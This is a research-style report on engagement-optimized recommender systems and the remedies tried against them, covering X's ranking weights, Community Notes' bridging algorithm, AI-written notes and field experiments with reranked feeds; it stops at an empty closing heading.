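# Remedies for AI products optimized toward engagement and other proxy metrics: what has been tried and what it did

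## How a proxy metric steers a product, and where a remedy can act

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from more than anyone could look through. Such systems order the posts on Facebook, the videos on YouTube and the songs that a music service plays next. The companies that run them say they want to show people what is valuable to them, but nobody can measure value for every user and every post. Engineers therefore build the systems around things they can count, such as clicks, likes and minutes watched. Such a count is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of the outcome it wants but cannot easily measure.

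The usual proxy is engagement, which *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. Retention, by contrast, is whether people keep coming back, and companies track it with measures such as the number of users active on a given day or in a given month. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's expert group report, *Better Feeds* (2025), lists the harms that critics connect with ranking by engagement, including low-quality content, overuse and political polarization. Remedies range from a new ranking formula to a law that makes a company publish its existing one, and what each can do depends on which part of the system it acts on.

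### From thousands of posts to a sorted list

According to the documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its "For You" feed, when a user opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a platform-wide search for posts that fit the user's past engagement. It discards duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked account. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. These include liking the post, replying to it, reposting it and lingering on it, as well as unwelcome actions like muting the author or reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by the total.

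Other large feeds work similarly. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes how lightweight models narrow thousands of candidates to the best 100, which a heavier model then scores. Meta says Facebook's feed uses more than 100 prediction models and acknowledges that no single prediction perfectly measures whether a post is valuable to someone.

The formula that combines the predictions into one score is the value function. For a user u and an item i it has this form:

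score(u, i) = w₁ · P₁(u, i) + w₂ · P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · Pₙ(u, i)

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will take one particular action on the item, and each w is the weight of that action. An unwelcome action gets a negative weight. Engineers can check the probabilities against what users go on to do, but somebody has to choose the weights, because click data can't determine how much a reply should count relative to a like until somebody has decided what the feed is for.

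Suppose a feed has to rank two posts, a friend's photo from a hike and an insulting post about a politician. A like has a weight of 1, and hiding a post has a weight of −10. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns differ only in the weight of a reply.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(hide) | Score if a reply weighs 8 | Score if a reply weighs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's hiking photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
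| Insulting political post | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

With a reply weight of 8, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.26 and the insult scores 0.08 + 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.48, so the insult ranks first. Halving the reply weight puts the photo first, even though the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same. The order flips at a reply weight of 5.25.

X made a change of this kind in the summer of 2026. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product. He wrote that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait (posts written to provoke), so X had given the reply prediction a 15-fold boost on friends' posts. The boost appears smaller in the code. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walkthrough of the code, X adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which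 quadruples it, and only for original posts whose author and reader follow each other.

According to the same walkthrough, the weights in X's code multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of what other viewers have done. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of −234, which people commonly misread as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. An action as rare as a report needs a very large weight to affect the total at all.

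### Why a click is not an endorsement

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a guest who keeps eating chips and has more than they would like. A host who assumes the guest wants more brings out more chips and makes the problem worse. Platforms that rank by likes and playtime are in the same position as the host, because people act on impulse or give too much weight to the present, and a log of their actions does not show which ones were considered choices.

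*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives a less obvious example, involving a music service. Someone at work puts on calm music and lets the service keep playing. Impulse determines how long they listen, and the platform earns more from longer sessions. If another kind of music keeps them listening longer, a system tuned to session length will drift toward it. The listener can steer it back only by making a deliberate effort to engage less with that music.

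Company staff describe the same gap. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023), three of whose authors worked at Meta, reports that Instagram users click on clickbait and then often say in surveys that it was not worthwhile. Researchers asked 715 X users about their personal values and compared the feed of accounts they follow with the feed that the algorithm selects. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to make it into the selected feed than posts that fit them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). This is good evidence that engagement diverges from users' values, but weaker evidence about what they want to read, since a person may have good reasons to follow the other side's arguments.

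Arcamona and colleagues argue that choosing to engage with something is a strong sign of getting value from it, and for a great many posts this is surely right. But Tom Cunningham, lead author of the 2024 paper, observes in his essay *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms have asked users directly about partisan or crude content and have often been disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes. Asking people what they value can therefore address the problem of a feed that gives users what they click on and later regret, but not the problem of a feed that fails everyone else by giving users what they sincerely want.

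Even a proxy that works well at first tends to get worse with use, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. In Strathern's later and more familiar wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

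Goodhart's law operates in a feed in two ways. The first is selection. A post's click appeal can be treated as its real value plus an error, where the error is whatever makes people click without benefiting them. Sorting by click appeal brings up both posts with high value and posts with a large error, and the balance between them depends on how common extreme errors are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works this out mathematically. It constructs a case where very large errors are relatively common and very large values are rare, and shows that pushing harder on the metric then ends in over-optimization. The second is that creators learn what the ranking favors and produce more of it, as Arcamona and colleagues point out, so the ranking formula affects which posts get made as well as the order in which they appear.

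### Four levels of "maximizing"

Cunningham and colleagues separate at least four things that "maximizes engagement" can mean for a platform. The highest level is company goals, such as daily active users, revenue or the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The second is team goals, which usually cover six to twelve months. A team measures its progress toward them against a holdout group, users who do not receive the team's changes. The third is launch decisions. Before releasing a feature, a team runs an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the changed product and compares them with the rest, typically for one to two weeks. The lowest level is the value function, with its weights on predicted actions.

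The goals at these levels can differ. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while leadership cares most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for slightly more retention. This helps explain why critics and companies end up arguing about different things. Arcamona and colleagues insist that Instagram does not aim to keep people on the platform for as long as possible. That can be true of the company's goal even if most terms in the ranking formula are predictions of engagement.

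In practice, a company can't set its goal at the top and calculate the right weights from it. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed method for finding the weights that maximize retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a company can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Data from ordinary use is more precise, but it makes it hard to separate the effect of the ranking from differences between users. The levels are therefore only loosely connected, and a repair at one can be undone at another.

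Automatic tuning could undo the halved reply weight from the example. Instagram's Explore page has hundreds of adjustable settings, and Meta describes an automatic search that can tune them. Engineers specify which settings it may change, which goal metric to raise and how much damage to other metrics they will tolerate. If the goal metric were the number of comments, such a search would tend to push the reply weight back up. If the engineers had locked that weight, the search could raise the weight on time spent reading comments and produce much the same feed. Halving the reply weight would have a lasting effect only if the engineers also changed the goal metric, or added what they wanted to protect to the list of metrics that must not fall.

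A launch test can stop a repair before it reaches most users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes a hypothetical team that cuts down on annoying notifications, sees daily minutes of use dip, and drops the change, although over several months it might have left users more satisfied and more likely to stay. Even a sound ranking formula would not prevent this, because the team decides whether to keep the change based on a two-week test of minutes of use.

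A value function can only reorder the posts that reach it. On Explore, a separate model fetches many of those posts, and Meta trains that model to predict engagement such as likes. Changing the weights at the end of the funnel does affect the light ranking model in the middle, which is trained to imitate the heavy one, but it does not retrain the model that fetches the candidates. Someone who rewrites the value function to favor calm, useful posts may therefore find few of them among the candidates.

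When executives announce that long-term satisfaction is now the goal, their decision can also have less effect lower in the company. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that companies in many cases tie employees' performance reviews and incentives closely to engagement. People whose promotion depends on a number will keep launching whatever raises it.

### Where each remedy acts

A chatbot trained on user approval has the same structure. Its developers collect people's judgments of its answers, train a reward model to predict that approval, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the training target is therefore a model of human judgment, not the judgment itself. Unlike a feed, which has to choose among existing posts, a chatbot can compose whatever scores best.

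The table groups the main types of remedy by the level at which each acts on a feed. Bridging means favoring content that gets approval from people who usually disagree. Well-being tools fit none of the four levels because they change the app around the feed without changing the ranking.

| Remedy | Where it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Value function | Gives weight to approval from people who usually disagree |
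| Ranking by what users say they value | Value function | Adds predicted survey answers or stated values to the predicted actions |
| Limits on how hard a metric is pushed | Value function and its tuning | Restrains the search for ever higher scores |
| Holdout groups and long-term metrics | Team goals and launch decisions | Judges a change over months instead of one or two weeks |
| Hidden like counts, break reminders, time limits | The app around the feed | Alters what users see next to a post, or when they stop |
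| Disclosure laws and audits | Any level, from outside the company | Opens weights, team metrics or risk assessments to outsiders |

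## Community Notes and the algorithm that rewards agreement across divides

Community Notes, the largest bridging system in use, lets users of X add short corrections to other people's posts; it does not rank a feed. Twitter (now X) began testing it as Birdwatch in January 2021. A contributor writes a note explaining why a post is misleading, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Software uses those ratings to determine whether the note appears publicly beneath the post.

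At first, a note was approved only if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful." That share is a poor proxy for quality when raters take sides. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites earlier research in which contributors tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics and reject notes by opponents. A large enough group on one side could therefore get a note approved on its own. On February 28, 2022, Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm.

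### How the algorithm scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which is a form of matrix factorization. Picture a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note, in which most cells are empty because most people rate few notes. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The software searches for a handful of numbers per rater and per note that reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. For a rater u and a note n, it predicts:

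rating(u, n) = μ + a(u) + b(n) + f(u) · g(n)

The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and a(u) is how lenient the rater is. The rater's viewpoint f(u) and the note's viewpoint g(n) are single numbers that can be positive or negative. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note's intercept, b(n), is the approval that remains once the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint.

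The software infers where raters sit on an axis of viewpoints from their ratings alone, without labels for left or right. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared this axis with the politics of X users in 13 countries and found that it captures the main political divide in each.

Only the intercept determines whether a note appears. Under the 2022 rules, a note was shown if its intercept was at least 0.40, marked as not helpful if it was −0.08 or less, and otherwise held for more ratings. Fitting the model also involves a penalty on large values, which Wojcik and colleagues made five times heavier for intercepts than for viewpoints, so that the model attributes approval to shared politics wherever possible.

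A note still needs a score of 0.40 to be shown, although one already on display can slip to 0.39 before it loses its place. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated with data to June 2026) found this by recalculating the scores with X's public code. X now runs several variants of the model side by side, and the original and three close relatives decide about 89% of cases.

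In an invented example, raters on one side have a viewpoint of +1, raters on the other have −1, μ is 0.3, and everyone is equally lenient, so a(u) is zero.

| | Helpful ratings from side one | Helpful ratings from side two | Share helpful | Viewpoint g | Intercept b | Majority rule (84%) | Bridging rule (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 | Shown | Not shown |
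| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, side one's average rating is 1, so 0.3 + b + g = 1. Side two's average is 0, so 0.3 + b − g = 0. Solving the two equations gives b = 0.2 and g = 0.5. For note B both averages are 0.8, which gives b = 0.5 and g = 0. Note B has half as many ratings and a lower share of helpful ones, yet it passes. (The penalty pulls both intercepts slightly toward zero without changing either result.)

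With these numbers, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus 0.3. Note A had nine times as many raters from side one as from side two, but that doesn't affect the result. If one side is unanimous, about 40% of the other side has to agree before the note appears.

Now suppose that ten people from side one all rate a note helpful and nobody from side two rates it. The ratings then determine only the sum, b + g = 0.7, and any split between b and g would fit. The penalty weights the intercept b five times as heavily as the viewpoint g, so it is smallest when g is five times as large as b. Unanimous praise from side one alone therefore gives the note an intercept of only about 0.12.

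### Whether the new rule picked better notes

In a survey in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading tweets with or without a note. Notes selected by the supermajority rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 41% for notes selected by matrix factorization. Republicans were about 10 percentage points more likely to find the matrix factorization notes helpful than the baseline notes, and Democrats about 3 points. But Twitter's researchers had used this survey to choose among candidate algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen one's effect. In a new survey the following April, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by about 26%.

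The switch may also have affected the contributors. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after it. Contributors divided less cleanly into two opposing camps after the switch, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. Ten evaluators who judged a sample of 160 notes rated the later ones higher, but the difference could be due to chance. The contributor pool was growing at the time, which may partly explain the weaker division, but the division also weakened among people who were active in both periods.

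### What happens to a post that gets a note

Wojcik and colleagues report that in an A/B test Twitter ran after its surveys, people who saw a note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post than people who did not. They consider this an underestimate because delays in the data put some people in the wrong group. The test also compares only individual users' decisions, so it misses the further reposts that are prevented when someone doesn't repost a false claim.

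*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of notes on whole posts. The study tracked 40,074 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,753 of them. The study compared each of these with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, chosen to match the post's engagement up to the moment its note went up. The estimated effect is the difference in engagement after that moment.

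| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46% | −11% |
| Likes | −44% | −13% |
| Replies | −23% | −7% |
| Views | −14% | −6% |

A second team, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), used a different method and a longer period. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* matched posts that had a displayed note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposting changed after the note appeared. The final version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, covers 237,180 posts and their chains of reposts from October 2022 to June 2024, and reports that a note reduces subsequent reposts by 61.2% on average. In the earlier version, where the average was 62.0%, the reduction grew from 39% in the first hour to 68% in the twelfth.

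Most of the difference between 46% and 61% seems to come from timing. The journal version of the synthetic-control study, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compares both teams' estimates over the same four months of 2023, and the second team's range from 46 to 55%. Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut reposts by about 25% in the program's first month and by about 70% after 21 months.

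The close agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that notes slow the spread of the posts they appear on. But both studies compare posts whose notes won approval from both sides with posts whose notes did not, so the estimates describe posts that people on both sides could accept were misleading. Notes might do less to slow posts that people share out of loyalty to their side.

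Some authors respond to a note by deleting their post. Chuai and colleagues found that 17.3% of posts with a displayed note later disappeared, compared with 9.8% of posts without one. University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers* describes a study that found a 32% increase in deletions. However, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 10,800 accounts that had received a public note with about 12,800 whose notes had stayed hidden, and found no detectable reduction in later misleading posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) also cites a 7.3% rise in negativity in the replies once a note appears.

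### Few notes, and late

The figures in the second column of the table above are much smaller than those in the first because most of the sharing is over by the time a note appears. If a 46% cut in reposts after a note appears removes only 11% of all reposts, about a quarter of all reposts were still to come at that point. Chuai and colleagues found that the median displayed note went up 18 hours after the post, while posts that received a note had collected half of their first 36 hours' reposts in a little over six hours.

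The process has become somewhat faster. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by early 2025, the median successful note appeared 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post and 4 hours and 47 minutes after someone submitted the note. Much of the delay therefore comes before anyone has written the note that succeeds.

Most misleading posts never get a visible note. In the sample that Slaughter and colleagues followed, 17% of posts with a proposed note eventually displayed one. If those posts had been reposted as often as the others, an 11% cut in their reposts would reduce reposts of all posts with a proposed note by about 2%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since posts that receive a note tend to spread more widely, but it excludes misleading posts for which nobody wrote a note. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that an analysis of the launch as a whole found no significant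 reduction in engagement with misleading posts, probably because the notes came too late.

Community Notes depends on a fairly small group of writers. By June 2026 about 1.4 million people had written or rated a note, and contributors had written 2.75 million notes, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. Around 40,000 people write at least one note each month. Since 2024 the top 1% of authors have written 36% of the notes that X displays. The share of notes that succeed has been falling since May 2024 and is now about one in ten.

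Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether people stop writing notes when their work isn't shown. They compared first-time contributors whose note scored just above the threshold for display with those whose note fell just below it. Those above the threshold were 9.6 percentage points more likely to write again, but the margin of error ran from −3 to +24 points, so there may be no effect. During an outage in May 2025, when X displayed no notes, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level.

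### Posts on which the two sides will not agree

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the most serious gap in coverage comes from the formula itself, and that more volunteers would not close it. The algorithm identifies whatever divides raters and discounts approval that follows that divide. In national politics this is the main political divide, so a correction that bears directly on it will tend to split the raters whether or not it is true. If 90% of one side and 20% of the other rate an accurate note as helpful, its intercept is 0.25 using the numbers from the worked example, and the note stays hidden.

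The evidence comes from 1.9 million notes and four elections. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election-related notes were displayed, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same weeks. Election-related notes were also displayed less often in Britain (8.2% against 10.9%), France (12.8% against 16.8%) and Germany (8.6% against 11.9%), though the gaps were narrower. Notes about scams and impersonation, which are not partisan, were displayed 39% of the time. Of Elon Musk's posts that drew a proposed note, 3% displayed one.

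These figures do not show how many of the failed notes were accurate. Elections may attract more partisan or badly sourced notes, which a sound rule ought to hold back. A note can also fail just because few people rated it. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the Washington think tank R Street, explains that X's category for notes that need more ratings includes both these notes and notes that a separate filter blocks because their ratings, though plentiful, are sharply divided.

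A case from June 2026 shows the difference between the two. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* traces a false rumor about the vote as it spread from anonymous accounts to the president of the United States. Contributors wrote 60 notes on posts repeating the rumor. Of these notes, 51 were accurate, but X displayed none of the 60. Nearly all had enough ratings but were deadlocked. This is one episode, but it is the failure Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's argument predicts.

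Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter acknowledged this problem in 2022, writing that the method needs some agreement between the parties and might in an extreme case work only for trivial topics. They said that in practice it was producing good notes on contentious political and health questions, and that they would keep monitoring it. They were partly right, since some election notes are shown to users, though in the United States this happens at about half the usual rate.

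There is also a case for accepting the gap. *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, finds that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes, and attributes this to the same features that make them slow and weak on polarizing topics. A lower threshold would increase the number of accurate notes on divisive posts, but also the number of notes that half the audience regards as an attack. X sets this balance through its choice of threshold and penalties, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out. The balance could also be wrong for reasons unrelated to politics. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds in simulations that the algorithm suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes, and that a small number of bad raters can make this worse.

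### AI writers and copies on other platforms

Since September 2025, AI accounts have written notes alongside the volunteers, and humans rate all the notes under the same rules. R Street examined the first seven months, in which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of these and 8.9% of the notes people wrote. This comparison slightly understates the human rate, because 17.6% of human notes argue that a post is not misleading, which AI accounts cannot do and X never displays. Leaving those notes out would raise the human rate to no more than 11%.

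Some of the AI accounts' advantage may come from choosing easier posts to write about. Still, they did better in every main topic category, including politics, where 15.8% of their notes succeeded, compared with 5.7% of human notes. Raters praised the AI notes for their directness, sources and neutral tone. This suggests that political notes fail partly because of how people write them and which posts they choose, neither of which the bridging rule dictates. But this explanation has limits, since AI accounts wrote 13 of the 60 notes on the Los Angeles rumor and all 60 failed.

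AI can write notes faster, but it doesn't add raters. R Street calculates that contributors submit 304 ratings for every AI note displayed and 908 for every human one, so AI notes use the volunteers' time better. But once submitted, both kinds took about six hours to reach a verdict. Over those seven months, AI accounts supplied 13.9% of displayed notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues now report that a handful of these accounts write the majority, while the number of successful notes by humans remains far below its peak.

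Other companies have copied the system. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, says the feature covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and that Meta relies on it instead of third-party fact-checking organizations. It is live in the United States, and Meta is starting tests in 16 Latin American countries. Ads, reels and stories are not eligible. Meta built its rating system on X's open-source algorithm, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who also list similar systems at YouTube and TikTok. If these systems keep X's formula, they will probably share its weakness on divisive posts.

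Replacing professional fact-checkers with notes carries a further risk, because the notes draw on the fact-checkers' work. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in the United States, notes citing a professional fact-check are shown 21.3% of the time, well above the average. The AI writers also typically cite fact-checkers, including Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP Fact Check, according to R Street.

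## Bridging applied to social media feeds

Platforms could also use the principle behind Community Notes to rank posts in a feed. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) proposed that platforms should by default reward content that brings opposing groups closer together. Ovadya argued that engagement ranking favors divisive posts and that a chronological feed favors whoever posts most, but did not expect bridging to be enough without other reforms. *Bridging Systems*, which Ovadya wrote with Luke Thorburn, develops the idea and describes a platform where people gain status for posts that appeal to both parties instead of for clever takedowns of their opponents.

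### Two methods with one name

Researchers use the word "bridging" for two different ways of ranking. One is based on who approves of a post. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, sorts its users into groups with similar opinions and ranks each comment by the product of the groups' approval rates. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other approve of a comment, it scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A comment with 40% approval in each group scores 0.16 and ranks higher. Community Notes uses a more elaborate method, matrix factorization, to make the same kind of judgment.

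The other method scores a post by how it is written rather than by who approves of it. A classifier, which is a model trained on examples that people have labeled, estimates how much compassion, curiosity or reasoning the text contains. The hope is that people on the other side will respond better to posts with these qualities.

Scoring a post's text and measuring its approval across political groups can give opposite results. A patient, well-argued case for abortion rights would get a high score for its text, though few opponents of abortion might like it. A rude joke about an airline losing luggage could please people in both parties and still get a low text score.

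Platforms have tried cross-group approval outside Community Notes. In 2020 Facebook worked on ranking comments by "diverse engagement," meaning positive reactions from people who usually disagree. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that Meta used such a signal for comments, citing a leaked internal document. In a pilot that began in June 2025, X asked some Community Notes contributors about ordinary posts that people with different viewpoints had liked. The pilot does not seem to have changed the main feed, and the ranking code X published in 2026 has no term for approval from people who disagree.

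### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of bridging in feeds did not need the platforms' cooperation. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, had experts judge the entries, and tested three of them along with two other algorithms they chose themselves. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted posts from Facebook, Reddit or X and sent them to the researchers' server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged, so that all groups had the same delay.

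The researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who completed a first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. The experiment ran for six months around the US presidential election, from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control group or one of five treatment groups, or arms, each with its own algorithm.

Two arms scored the text of posts and comments with classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that also helped fund these arms. *Uprank Bridging* sorts by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracts two penalties:

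score = B − ½M − ½T

B is the same average of six scores. M averages the scores for manipulative or hostile persuasion, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and T averages the scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

*Diverse Approval* is the arm closest to Ovadya and Thorburn's proposal. It replaces political posts with other political posts that are predicted to appeal to both parties. The predictions come from OpenAI's small language model GPT-4o-mini, not from users' likes. The model rates from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and a post needs at least a 3 for both. The researchers did not systematically validate these ratings.

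The remaining two arms are bridging only in a loose sense. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California. *Add News* fills up to 15% of the feed with posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied political leanings.

The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Across all five arms, an index of it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, when even 0.05 would count as small. Participants rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other on a 100-point scale, and the treatments narrowed that gap by about 1.5 points. Participants warmed slightly to the other party and cooled about as much toward their own. The change in the index is statistically significant,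 meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large, but the 1.5-point change by itself narrowly misses significance.

The table gives the results for each arm against the control group. Asterisks mark results that are significant at the usual 5% level.

| Arm | Polarization (sd) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reported experience (sd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
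| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 | −0.068* |

Only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* individually produced a statistically significant reduction in polarization. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, so one result of this strength could be due to chance. Polarization moved in the same direction in all five arms, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the arms share one control group and so are not independent confirmations. The researchers selected these five algorithms for their promise, so Stafford goes too far in *Another algorithm is possible* by inferring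 that the platforms' own algorithms tend to polarize and that most alternatives would be an improvement.

*Diverse Approval*, the arm closest to the original proposal, had disappointing results. It had the smallest estimated effect on polarization, and it cut time on X by half a minute a day, about a sixth of the average. But the margin of error for the effect on polarization runs from a reduction of about 0.05 standard deviations to an increase of about 0.02, so the arm may have worked as well as the best ones. Replacing political posts can't fully explain the drop in time on X, since *Challenging Stereotypes* also replaced them and time on X went up.

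Across all the arms combined, Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7%) on Facebook and 0.2 minutes (about 11%) on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%) on X. Their supplementary results give nearly the same figures for the two text-scoring arms alone, so the headline numbers may leave out the other three arms. A simple average of the five arms is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. With either set of figures, people can spend slightly more time on a feed after outsiders rearrange it, even though its owner has presumably tuned it for engagement. In their summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team say they don't know why X differed from the other two platforms.

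Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The questions asked whether in the past two weeks they had made a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests that news about the other side may be discouraging, or that the algorithms may have needed user testing. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization without a significant decline in experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

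Well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly. People did not get better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the algorithm was adding news to their feeds. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

### What other experiments found

The technique came from an earlier experiment on X, published in Science as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). According to the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing. After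 three days with their normal feed, some of the 1,256 participants spent a week with these posts pushed far down the page, while others saw more of them than usual.

People who saw fewer polarizing posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. In surveys shown inside the feed, people who saw fewer polarizing posts also reported less anger and sadness, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

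Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with this 2.1 and see the start of a replicable line of research, but the two numbers measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about warmth toward the other party, whereas the 1.5 points also include cooling toward one's own. If each accounted for half of the 1.5 points, the comparable figure would be about 0.7. The experiments agree on the direction, and in both, a method that moved hostile posts down the feed had a significant effect. *Uprank Bridging*, which only rewarded good qualities, had no significant effect, although the Challenge was too small to show that the penalties made the difference.

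A third field experiment tested a feed that reduces the reach of very frequent posters. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own ranking, and randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the comparison between an engagement feed, a newest-first feed and this "diversified extremity" feed, which also makes toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

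Brady's feed is related to bridging but differs from it because it does not check for approval from both sides. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, Brady says that the team makes no top-down decision about content and only evens out users' voices. But the feed also screens for toxicity and promotes constructive dialogue, which is hard to reconcile with that description. The effects of those choices can't be separated from the effect of quieting frequent posters.

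*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that this feed showed people 6 to 7% less content about group conflict, morality and emotion than the engagement feed. It also gave them a more accurate idea of how acceptable others found toxic political posts. After the election, people who had it enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. But over eight weeks, it did not significantly change how much animosity they perceived between the parties.

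Large experiments with Meta during the 2020 election, including one that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, had found no effect on polarization either. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team attributes the difference to what the algorithms selected. Showing people more posts from the other side is a blunter change than choosing the ones they might listen to. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has compared the two approaches directly.

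### A feed that people like and that misleads them

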